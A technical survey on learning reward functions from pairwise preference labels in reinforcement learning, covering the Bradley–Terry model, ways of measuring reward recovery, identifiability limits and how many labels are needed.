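# Recovering a reward function from few preference labels on trajectories

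## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what recovering it means

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons between pairs of its own recorded behaviours. A teacher, who may be a person, a program or another AI model, picks the better of two recordings. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such answers, and the agent then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Collecting the answers is the most demanding part. A task typically takes hundreds or thousands of them, and the learned reward function often differs from the one the teacher had in mind. Much of the research therefore aims to learn a better reward from fewer answers. Whether a method achieves this depends on how "better" is measured, and the measures in use can give conflicting results.

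### Rewards, and the trouble with writing them

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent is in a *state* (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action* (the torques on its motors). The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses the action. A *reward function* turns each state and action into a number, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Many authors also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

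All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how to do this for a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg, because the function has to work from the robot's sensor readings. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but the agent will then maximise the approximation. There is also a trade-off in how often to give rewards. A reward given only on success is easy to write, but learning algorithms struggle with such rare signals. More frequent rewards for partial progress help them learn but also make shortcuts possible, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) explains.

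Even specialists find it hard to set a reward function by hand for a toy problem. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft must land between two flags. Five of them worked without a score for how well their weights matched an expert's preferences. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The six who saw the score made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. With groups this small, the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the estimated gap is rough. But participants were given the right eight terms for the reward function, whereas in most real tasks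 the designer must also work out which terms to include.

### The training loop

Preference-based methods replace the hand-written function with a *reward model*, usually a neural network, and train it alongside the policy:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm stores the resulting trajectories (the recorded sequences of states and actions).
2. The algorithm cuts short segments out of the stored trajectories, often 50 steps long, and puts a pair of them to the teacher. Such a pair is a *query*.
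3. The teacher answers with a *preference label*: one segment is better, or the two are equally good. If the teacher cannot compare them, the algorithm discards the query.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. The agent goes on training, with the reward model's output in place of a reward from the environment, and the cycle starts again.

Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons since at least the early 2010s, mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks in 2017 and trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. Most later methods change one part of the training loop that Christiano and colleagues used and keep the rest.

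Collecting labels throughout training matters because the agent keeps changing. Labels on early, clumsy segments carry little information about how to tell good play from very good play. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The drawback of refitting the reward repeatedly is that it changes while the policy is training on it. Later algorithms such as PEBBLE therefore rescore all the stored experience after each refit.

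### From a label to a reward

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how the teacher's answers depend on the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat G(\sigma)$ for the predicted return of a segment σ, which is the sum of $\hat r$ over its steps. The probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat G(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G(\sigma^1)-\hat G(\sigma^2))}}.$$

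If two trajectories have predicted returns of 3 and 2, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.73. Returns of 5 and 2 give 0.95. Returns of 103 and 102 give 0.73 again, because the probability depends only on the difference. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

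$$L=-\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big],$$

where y is 1 if the teacher chose segment 1, 0 if the teacher chose segment 2, and ½ for a tie. If the teacher did choose segment 1, the loss is 0.31 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. If the teacher chose segment 2, it is 1.31 and 3.05. So a label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model very little, while a label that contradicts one changes it a lot. That is awkward when the contradiction is a slip of the finger. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from ever rising above 0.95.

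The reward model scores single steps, and the policy trains on those scores, but a label constrains only the difference between two segments' total scores. Take a preferred segment of five steps with a predicted return of 3. The loss is the same whether the steps score 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, or 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, or 0.6 each, but the policy would learn different things from each. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between how the model is trained and how it is used. More labels narrow the choice, because similar steps appear in other segments alongside different steps. When labels are few, the selection among the many reward functions that fit can become arbitrary, as *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) points out.

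The labels also do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to the score of every step leaves the difference in total score between two segments of equal length unchanged. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that a uniform shift in the return of all trajectories does not affect the choice of policy, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero. But a shift *per step* is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. In a maze where the episode ends at the goal, a positive score on every step rewards the agent for staying away from the goal.

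### Normalised return

What would it mean, then, to have recovered the teacher's reward? The usual answer looks at the policy. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, define

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{\text{average true return of the policy trained on preferences}}{\text{average true return of a policy trained on the true reward}}.$$

If the first policy earns 600 and the second 800, the normalised return is 0.75. On robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues use the success rate instead. Both are easy to measure in simulation, where a scripted teacher (a program that computes its labels from a known reward) stands in for the person. Verma and Metcalf's 2024 paper reports better "reward recovery", meaning better results on these two measures.

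The ratio can exceed 1 because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one. It is also misleading when returns are negative. In a maze task used in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19 and one trained on a preference-based reward model scored −5.57, which gives a ratio of 1.07 even though the second policy is worse.

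A more serious problem is that a policy can be right while the reward model is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give a small example, shown here with added numbers. An agent can go to one of three places, A, B or C, whose true rewards are 10, 5 and 0. The reward model assigns them 10, 0 and 5, swapping B and C. The agent still goes to A, so its normalised return is 1, the maximum. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C and earns 0, when B would have given it 5. Conversely, a correct reward model can look bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it.

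### Comparing the two rewards directly

In simulation one can skip the policy and compare the reward model with the true reward. The simplest comparison is of rankings. Kendall's tau-b counts the pairs of items that the two rewards put in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q):

$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the pairs tied under only one of the two rewards. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. In the example, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so it is 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues build their alignment score on the same formula but put a person's own preferences in place of the true reward, which makes it usable outside simulation.

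A learned reward's score can depend on whether one ranks states or trajectories. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed Spearman's rank correlation (another measure between −1 and 1) over single states, and Kendall's tau over the returns of whole trajectories. On a simulated hopping robot, one method scored only 0.65 on states but 0.93 on trajectories, while their own scored 0.95 on states and 0.91 on trajectories. They prefer the single-state measure because, they argue, preferences fix a reward only up to a transformation that preserves order. But such a transformation of the step rewards can reverse a preference between segments. Suppose three kinds of step have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. The model ranks the steps perfectly, but it can still rank segments wrongly. A segment made of the best and the worst step has a higher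 true return than one made of two middling steps, 3 against 2, but the model gives it a lower one, 1.5 against 2.

Gleave and colleagues proposed distances that take account of size as well as order. Both of the ones that matter here rest on the Pearson distance

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two sets of numbers. The distance is 0 at a correlation of 1, 0.71 at a correlation of 0, and 1 at a correlation of −1. It rises steeply at first: a correlation of 0.98 already means a distance of 0.1.

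*Episode-return correlation* applies this to the returns that the two rewards assign to a collection of episodes. In the A, B, C example it is 0.5. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on an 8×8 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. They restricted two reward models to values between −1 and 0, and measured distances of 0.54 and 0.82 from the true reward. Both models produced the optimal policy. By the formula above, a distance of 0.82 means a correlation of about −0.34, so the returns under that model tended to fall as the true returns rose. The policy could still be optimal because of the restriction on values. When every step has a negative reward and the goal has a reward of zero, heading for the goal is optimal under many different choices of step rewards.

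The other distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares rewards transition by transition, but first removes differences that cannot matter. Programmers often add hints to a reward in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some number attached to each state, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over an episode these hints cancel except at the two ends, so they leave the best policy unchanged. This is *potential shaping*. EPIC strips it out by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

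$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then takes the Pearson distance between the two results. Episode-return correlation lacks this step and can go wrong when episodes start in different places. On one task it put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, where EPIC correctly gave a distance of practically zero.

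EPIC can also detect errors that no policy in the original environment would reveal. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid, one of which had a cliff beside the path. The same route is best under both if every move succeeds, but the cliff makes a detour worthwhile if the agent may slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most a constant times its EPIC distance from the true reward. This bound is loose because the constant contains 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at γ = 0.99, and grows with the size of the reward. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this kind is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns available in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that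 EPIC's averaging step evaluates the reward model on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its output is unreliable.

The measured distance between two rewards also depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward identical to the true one except for a "mirage", a far-off spot that gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and practically zero on expert behaviour. Only a mixture of the two revealed the difference, with a distance of 0.40. A policy trained on the mirage reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.

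### The relearning test

A mirage of this sort can arise by accident, and the *relearning test* checks for one. The experimenter freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from random initial parameters, and scores that policy by the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues for this test because the original policy was trained alongside the reward model. If only the original policy works, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function that can train new ones.

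We can add a fourth place, D, to the example, with a true reward of −10. The original agent settled on A early, so no query included D, and the reward model happens to give D a reward of 20. Normalised return is still 1, and a ranking of A, B and C does not reveal the error. A new agent first explores at random, and if it finds D, it will stay there. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in its experiments, where optimising a wrong reward drove the policy away from the training data, to places where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. The relearning test exposes the error at D only if the new agent finds D, and it will not expose the mix-up of B and C while the road to A is open, because the new agent goes to A as well.

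## Theory: what comparisons can determine, and how many are needed

A reward model can be wrong because the teacher gave too few preference labels, or because no number of labels of that kind would determine the reward. More labels help only in the first case, so it makes sense to ask what an unlimited supply would determine before asking how many are needed.

### Rewards that fit the same labels

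*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function that maps a reward to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy if all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies.

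How much comparisons can determine about the reward depends on what the teacher compares and what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. The table gives the results for finite environments and unlimited labels. It leaves out the rewards of steps that can never occur, because no comparison can reveal them.

| What the teacher compares | How the teacher answers | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
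| Segments of every length | Bradley–Terry | Nothing |
| Whole episodes | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Segments of every length | Without error | The scale of the reward; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Whole episodes | Without error | At least the scale, and the same potential shaping |

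The result in the top row is so favourable because "every length" includes a comparison between a single step and an empty segment, whose return is zero. If a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the step 73% of the time, the step's reward is 1. In practice, nobody asks a teacher to make such comparisons, and the two segments have equal length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segment lengths are limited.

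Comparisons of whole episodes leave potential shaping undetermined because the terms it adds to the reward cancel except at the two ends. In a segment cut from the middle of an episode, the end terms depend on where the segment starts and stops, so they can change the label. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves their alignment score unchanged if and only if the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states.

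A teacher who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts reveals more than one who never errs. An error-free teacher reveals only which return is higher, while a Bradley–Terry teacher errs more often when the returns are close, so the error rate measures the gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose an agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and of winning a prize. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10, but an error-free teacher who compares outcomes ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11.

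A Bradley–Terry teacher would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,100 queries if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. The labels can therefore distinguish the two rewards in principle. In practice, distinguishing them would take tens of thousands of repeats of one query, unless some other segment offered a closer comparison. The teacher's errors would also have to follow the logistic curve far into its tail, which accidental misclicks do not.

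Short segments can hide trade-offs even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can cross a flower bed in one step, with a penalty of 10, or go around it in two. The detour is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4, but worse if each has a penalty of 6. An error-free teacher who compares single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because one step of the detour always beats crossing the flower bed. Longer segments would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar example for any segment length by making the detour one step longer than the segment.

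### Adding a constant to every step

When the segments being compared have equal length, adding the same amount to the reward of every step leaves the predicted probability of every label unchanged, so the labels cannot determine that amount. This limit does not depend on the teacher's errors.

In an 8×8 grid, an agent starts in one corner and the episode ends when it reaches the goal in the opposite corner, 14 steps away. The true reward is −1 per step, so the direct route earns −14 and wandering for 100 steps earns −100. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1 per step, and the two returns become 14 and 100. Under either reward, all segments of equal length have equal returns, so both rewards predict a 50% chance for every label on a pair of such segments and fit any set of these labels equally well. However, a policy trained on the true reward heads for the goal, while one trained on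 the altered reward avoids it for as long as possible. Discounting does not remove this difference. At γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 per step gives a return of 13.1 on the direct route and 100 for wandering forever.

The shift is harmless in tasks that run for a fixed number of steps or never end. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force episodes to a fixed length. In their own grid worlds, where episodes could end early, reward learning from returns failed badly until they added a stopgap.

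Comparisons between segments of different lengths would reveal the shift. At −1 per step, a three-step segment has a return of −3 and a five-step segment has a return of −5, so the teacher prefers the shorter one with probability 0.88. At +1 per step, that probability is 0.12. Another option is to assume the sign of the reward. Verma and Metcalf restricted their grid-world rewards to values between −1 and 0, which ruled out the positive version before they saw any labels.

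### The same total on different steps

A label also doesn't show which steps produced a trajectory's total reward. Suppose a robot can approach a door, open it, or stand idle, and two reward models score these steps as follows.

| Two-step segment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, open | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Idle, idle | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Approach, idle | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

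In every labelled segment, the robot either approaches the door and opens it or stands idle throughout. The models make the same predictions for every query on these segments, and both give a 73% probability that the teacher prefers opening the door to idling. But their predictions differ for a new segment in which the robot walks up to the door and stops. Model A gives this segment a 27% chance of being preferred to idling, while model B gives it 88%. A policy trained on model B would approach the door and never open it, because model B gives opening a lower reward than standing still.

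More labels on the same two kinds of segment would change nothing because they would add no variety, while a single query about the new segment would probably resolve the ambiguity. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows how varied trajectories limit this kind of cancellation, in which a reward model scores the steps before some state too high and the steps after it too low. If trajectories combine each route into that state with many routes out, errors that vary from route to route cannot all cancel. An error that is the same on every route in can still cancel against one that is the same on every route out, but then the two errors don't change the total reward of any complete trajectory. In the example, the robot always leaves the doorway by opening the door, so there is only one route out.

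### Judging segments by regret

All of this assumes that the teacher compares returns. On the grid with −1 per step, such a teacher would be indifferent between two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it, since both earn −2. Most people would prefer the steps towards the goal. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that teachers judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.

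Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for the highest obtainable after taking action a in s. The *regret* of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The best action in a state has zero regret, and every other action has positive regret. If the environment is deterministic, the sum simplifies to V\*(start) − [G(σ) + V\*(end)], where G(σ) is the segment's return. The probability of a preference has the same logistic form as before, with lower regret in place of higher return:

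$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

A state ten steps from the goal is worth −10. Two steps towards the goal lead to a state worth −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps away lead to a state worth −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The teacher now prefers the steps towards the goal with probability 0.98. The constant shift now affects preferences too. Entering the goal has no regret at −1 per step, but it has a large regret at +1 per step because it forfeits all later reward.

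Knox and colleagues consider a teacher who labels every pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often, according to regret. They prove that any reward that then minimises the cross-entropy loss under the regret model has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This holds for every segment length, with or without errors in the labels, and even if the learner does not know the discount factor. The proof uses the fact that regret is never negative, so the segments the teacher ranks highest are exactly those made up of optimal actions. Together, these segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

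The guarantee covers optimal policies in the environment where the teacher gave the labels, and may not carry over to another. Regret depends on the reward only through Q\*, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such data are consistent with any expected reward for a step whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, if the reward may depend on the next state.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the teacher can recognise optimal behaviour on sight. In a game of chance, the teacher must judge the decision and ignore the luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins. Computing regret requires V\* and Q\* for each candidate reward, so the learner must solve the task again every time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues therefore use an approximation in their experiments. On one grid-based delivery task, they found that regret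 predicted people's labels better than return did.

Assuming that the teacher compares segments by regret can do harm if the teacher actually compares returns. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) constructs an environment in which this mismatch produces a reward that conflicts with the teacher's preferences. In every state, at least one action must have zero regret, however bad all the options are. The regret model therefore cannot fit the labels of a teacher who marks a segment down for an unpleasant but unavoidable step.

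The paper's alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the final state to the segment's return, giving G(σ) + V(end). Setting V to zero everywhere gives back the ordinary return, so a learner that assumes bootstrapped return still recovers a suitable reward from a teacher who compares returns. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. In a deterministic environment, bootstrapped return agrees with the regret model whenever both segments start in the same state, because the two formulas differ only in the value of the start state. But the learner has to infer from the same labels both what the teacher rewards and what the teacher expects to happen after the segment ends, which is a drawback when labels are few.

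### How much one label can tell

Ties aside, a preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. With n error-free labels there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, and a learner can tell apart at most that many rewards. Distinguishing 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least 10 labels, since 2⁹ is only 512. If the teacher gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, each label carries at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where

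$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The minimum rises to about 19.

The Lunar Lander reward function described earlier had eight weights. Placing each weight at one of 16 levels takes 32 bits, so it needs at least 32 error-free labels, or 61 if a tenth are wrong. Budgets of hundreds or thousands of labels are far above this minimum, partly because reaching it would require every query to split the remaining candidates in half. If the learner can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, the label provides at most 0.29 bits. With only such queries, a problem that would take 10 labels at one bit each would take at least 35. Pairs of segments drawn at random are often that predictable, for instance when the robot walks in one and lies on its back in the other.

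Ranking several segments can provide more information than comparing two. Four segments have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking provides up to 4.6 bits. Sorting four items by pairwise comparison takes up to five comparisons, so the ranking replaces about five labels at best, and it may not save the teacher any effort.

A label can be unpredictable and still carry little information about the reward. Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, segment 1 has the higher return by 5, and under the other, segment 2 has the higher return by 5. The learner expects either answer with equal probability, and the label carries 0.94 bits. If the gap is 0.1 instead, the two answers are still equally likely, but the label carries only 0.002 bits because the teacher's answer is close to random under both rewards. The learner would need more than 500 such labels to gain one bit.

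### When the teacher does not notice the difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a teacher's answers can be close to random even when the gap is large. A gripper may slip for a moment in a long recording, and the teacher may miss it. Xing writes the log-odds of the teacher's answer as

$$\log\frac{P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)}{P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)}=\eta+\beta\Delta.$$

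Here Δ is the true difference in value, β measures how much of that difference the teacher perceives, and η is a bias, for example towards the segment on the left. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case η = 0 and β = 1. If both are zero, the label is a fair coin flip and carries no information about the reward.

Xing proves how many labels it takes just to decide which of two segments is better. Suppose that the true gap is known to be δ in one direction or the other, that there is no bias, and that the learner may be wrong with probability at most α. The number of labels must then satisfy

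$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

For α = 5%, that means at least 4 labels if βδ = 1 and at least 324 if βδ = 0.1, so the lower bound rises about a hundredfold when the labeler's attention falls tenfold.

A more general theorem covers M equally likely candidate rewards and holds however cleverly the learner picks its queries. The probability of settling on the wrong candidate is at least

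$$1-\frac{\sum_t d_t+\ln 2}{\ln M},$$

where d_t is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that any two candidates predict for query t. This divergence measures how easily one can tell two sets of probabilities apart. With 1,000 candidates, an error rate below 10% requires the d_t to add up to about 5.5. If each query contributes only 0.005, as it does for a pair with βδ = 0.1, the learner needs about 1,100 labels. Ten would have been the minimum with a perfectly attentive teacher.

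Uneven attention causes errors that extra labels cannot fix. In one version of an example from Xing, three items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The teacher prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C also 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority preference is correct for every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, because B wins more often overall (an average of 1.28 wins per round of three comparisons, against 1.20 for A). The data show that no single set of scores explains the answers, since the log-odds of A over B and of B over C do not add up to those of A over C. But the choice probabilities alone cannot establish the true values, because many combinations of reward, attention and bias produce the same probabilities.

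It is uncertain how common this is among real teachers. Xing found more inconsistencies of this type than chance would explain (p = 0.008) in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. But describing the votes with a single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed probabilities, and pooling votes from different people on different questions can create the same pattern.

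### How the count grows with features, reward range and coverage

Lower bounds give the number of labels below which success is impossible, while upper bounds give a number that suffices under certain assumptions. The easiest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of p known features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can then be enough, if the teacher also states *how much* better one trajectory is than another. The paper adds that a real dataset should need significantly more, since nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to choose.

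Ordinary preference labels are noisier and coarser. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that gathers its own trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a separate algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any reward the learner proposes. Their method then produces a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible after about

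$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted loss quadruples the number, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight.

The factor κ is the largest value that 1/[P(1 − P)] can take, where P is the predicted probability of a preference, so it depends on the range of returns. If two returns can differ by at most 5, κ is about 150. If they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000. κ grows this quickly because the answer is nearly certain when one segment is far better than the other, and so gives little information about how much better it is. Prizes of 9 and 11 were hard to tell apart for the same reason. For earlier methods with comparable guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grew with κ².

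The formula describes the worst case, so it is unsuitable as a label budget. With eight features, a maximum difference of 5 and ε = 0.1, it gives 7.7 million labels before any constants. Easier cases can take far fewer, particularly if the learner chooses its queries well. In the worst case, choosing queries well does not change how fast the required number of labels grows.

Jia and colleagues study the other common situation, in which the trajectories already exist and one fixed policy produced them. They bound the error in the predicted difference in return between a trajectory from one policy and a trajectory from another. With high probability, the average error is at most a constant times

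$$H^{3/2}\,V e^{2V}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of labels, H the length of an episode, V the largest possible return, N the number of candidate functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. The bound again grows exponentially with V, which the paper calls a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. Raising V from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of labels needed for the same accuracy by about 220.

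The factor C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often the old policy did. If the new policy makes a move in half of all episodes and the old policy made it in 1%, C is at least 50. In the door example, the data contain no case of standing idle at the door, so for a policy that does this, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

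Many earlier bounds used the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be far larger. For example, suppose an agent goes through a corridor of 50 rooms with two buttons in each, and moves to the next room whichever one it presses. The old policy presses at random and the new one always presses the left button. The ratio is 2 for single steps but 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for whole trajectories, because the old policy almost never pressed left 50 times in a row. Jia and colleagues prove that the ratio for single steps is enough, which explains how a learner can hope to judge trajectories unlike any the teacher has seen, provided that the individual steps are familiar.

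An agent that explores for itself can seek out the missing steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that the number of preference labels needed can then be polynomial in the episode length and in a measure of how varied the environment's states and actions are. Their algorithm chooses the reward and the estimates of future return jointly. They show, for learning from total rewards, that fitting the reward first and then exploring using that fit can fail because the agent can get stuck in a region where its exploration yields no useful data. In the worst case, no finite number of episodes is enough. The usual training loop also fits its reward model separately, but the counterexample does not show how often the problem arises in ordinary tasks.

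Chen and colleagues also construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d numbers through a linear function followed by a simple nonlinear one. A learner that sees the reward of each step needs on the order of d² episodes, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. Preference labels are weaker feedback than totals, so a learner cannot always recover a reward from few labels, even when the reward has few parameters. This is consistent with the favourable results above, which assume either good coverage or a linear reward.

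### Margin and connectivity

Coverage has a counterpart that applies to the comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask how often a learned score puts two new items, such as segments or answers from a language model, in the right order. They call the true difference in score between two items, Δ\*, the *margin*. If the learned difference is off by less than the margin, the order is still right.

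How large the error is depends on *connectivity*. For two candidate scores f and g, write Δf and Δg for the differences they predict between the items in a pair. Connectivity is then

$$\lambda=\min_{f,g}\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over the pairs compared in the data}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over the test items}}.$$

A small λ means that two candidates nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test items. In the door example, models A and B agree on all the labelled comparisons but disagree on the new segment, so λ is zero. For linear scores, λ reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the comparisons vary along the combination of features that they test least.

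The resulting bound says that, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy}\ge\max_k\left[\Pr(|\Delta^*|\ge k)-\frac{D\,K}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where D is a constant and K grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as labels accumulate, no faster than 1/√n. Suppose that 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and that DK is 0.01. If λ is 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy is at least 82%. If λ is 0.1, this choice of k guarantees only 50%, the same as guessing. Large margins help here even though predictable answers carry little information. A margin is a fact about the true reward, while predictability depends on what the learner already knows, and a wide gap whose direction the learner does not know makes for an excellent query.

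Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with small neural networks. Spreading the true scores further apart without changing their order raised accuracy, especially when there were few labels. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, as one would expect of a worst-case measure. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

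They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections of preferences between written responses and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the largest margins and the best accuracy, 82%. Training on SHP, which had the highest connectivity and the smallest margins, gave 78%. The other two collections gave 74% and 75%, and the one that gave 75% had only a quarter of the other's connectivity. Four data points offer at most loose support for the theory.

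### What the bounds leave out for neural networks

None of these bounds gives a usable number for a neural reward model trained on a few hundred labels. They assume that the true reward is among the candidates, or close to one, and that training finds the candidate with the lowest loss, but neither is certain for a neural network. A bigger problem is that the bounds weaken as the candidates become more numerous or flexible. A large network can fit almost any pattern of a few hundred labels, including random ones, so the guaranteed accuracy drops below that of guessing.

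In an experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, a small network had to learn the scores of 16 items in 16 contexts, which is only 256 values, all between −1 and 1. It had the same architecture as the network that generated the scores. The root-mean-square error was 0.24 with 128 labels, 0.25 with 512, 0.19 with 2,048 and 0.10 with 32,768, so 256 times as many labels cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Narrow margins explain part of this, since with scores between −1 and 1, even the clearest preference has a probability below 88%.

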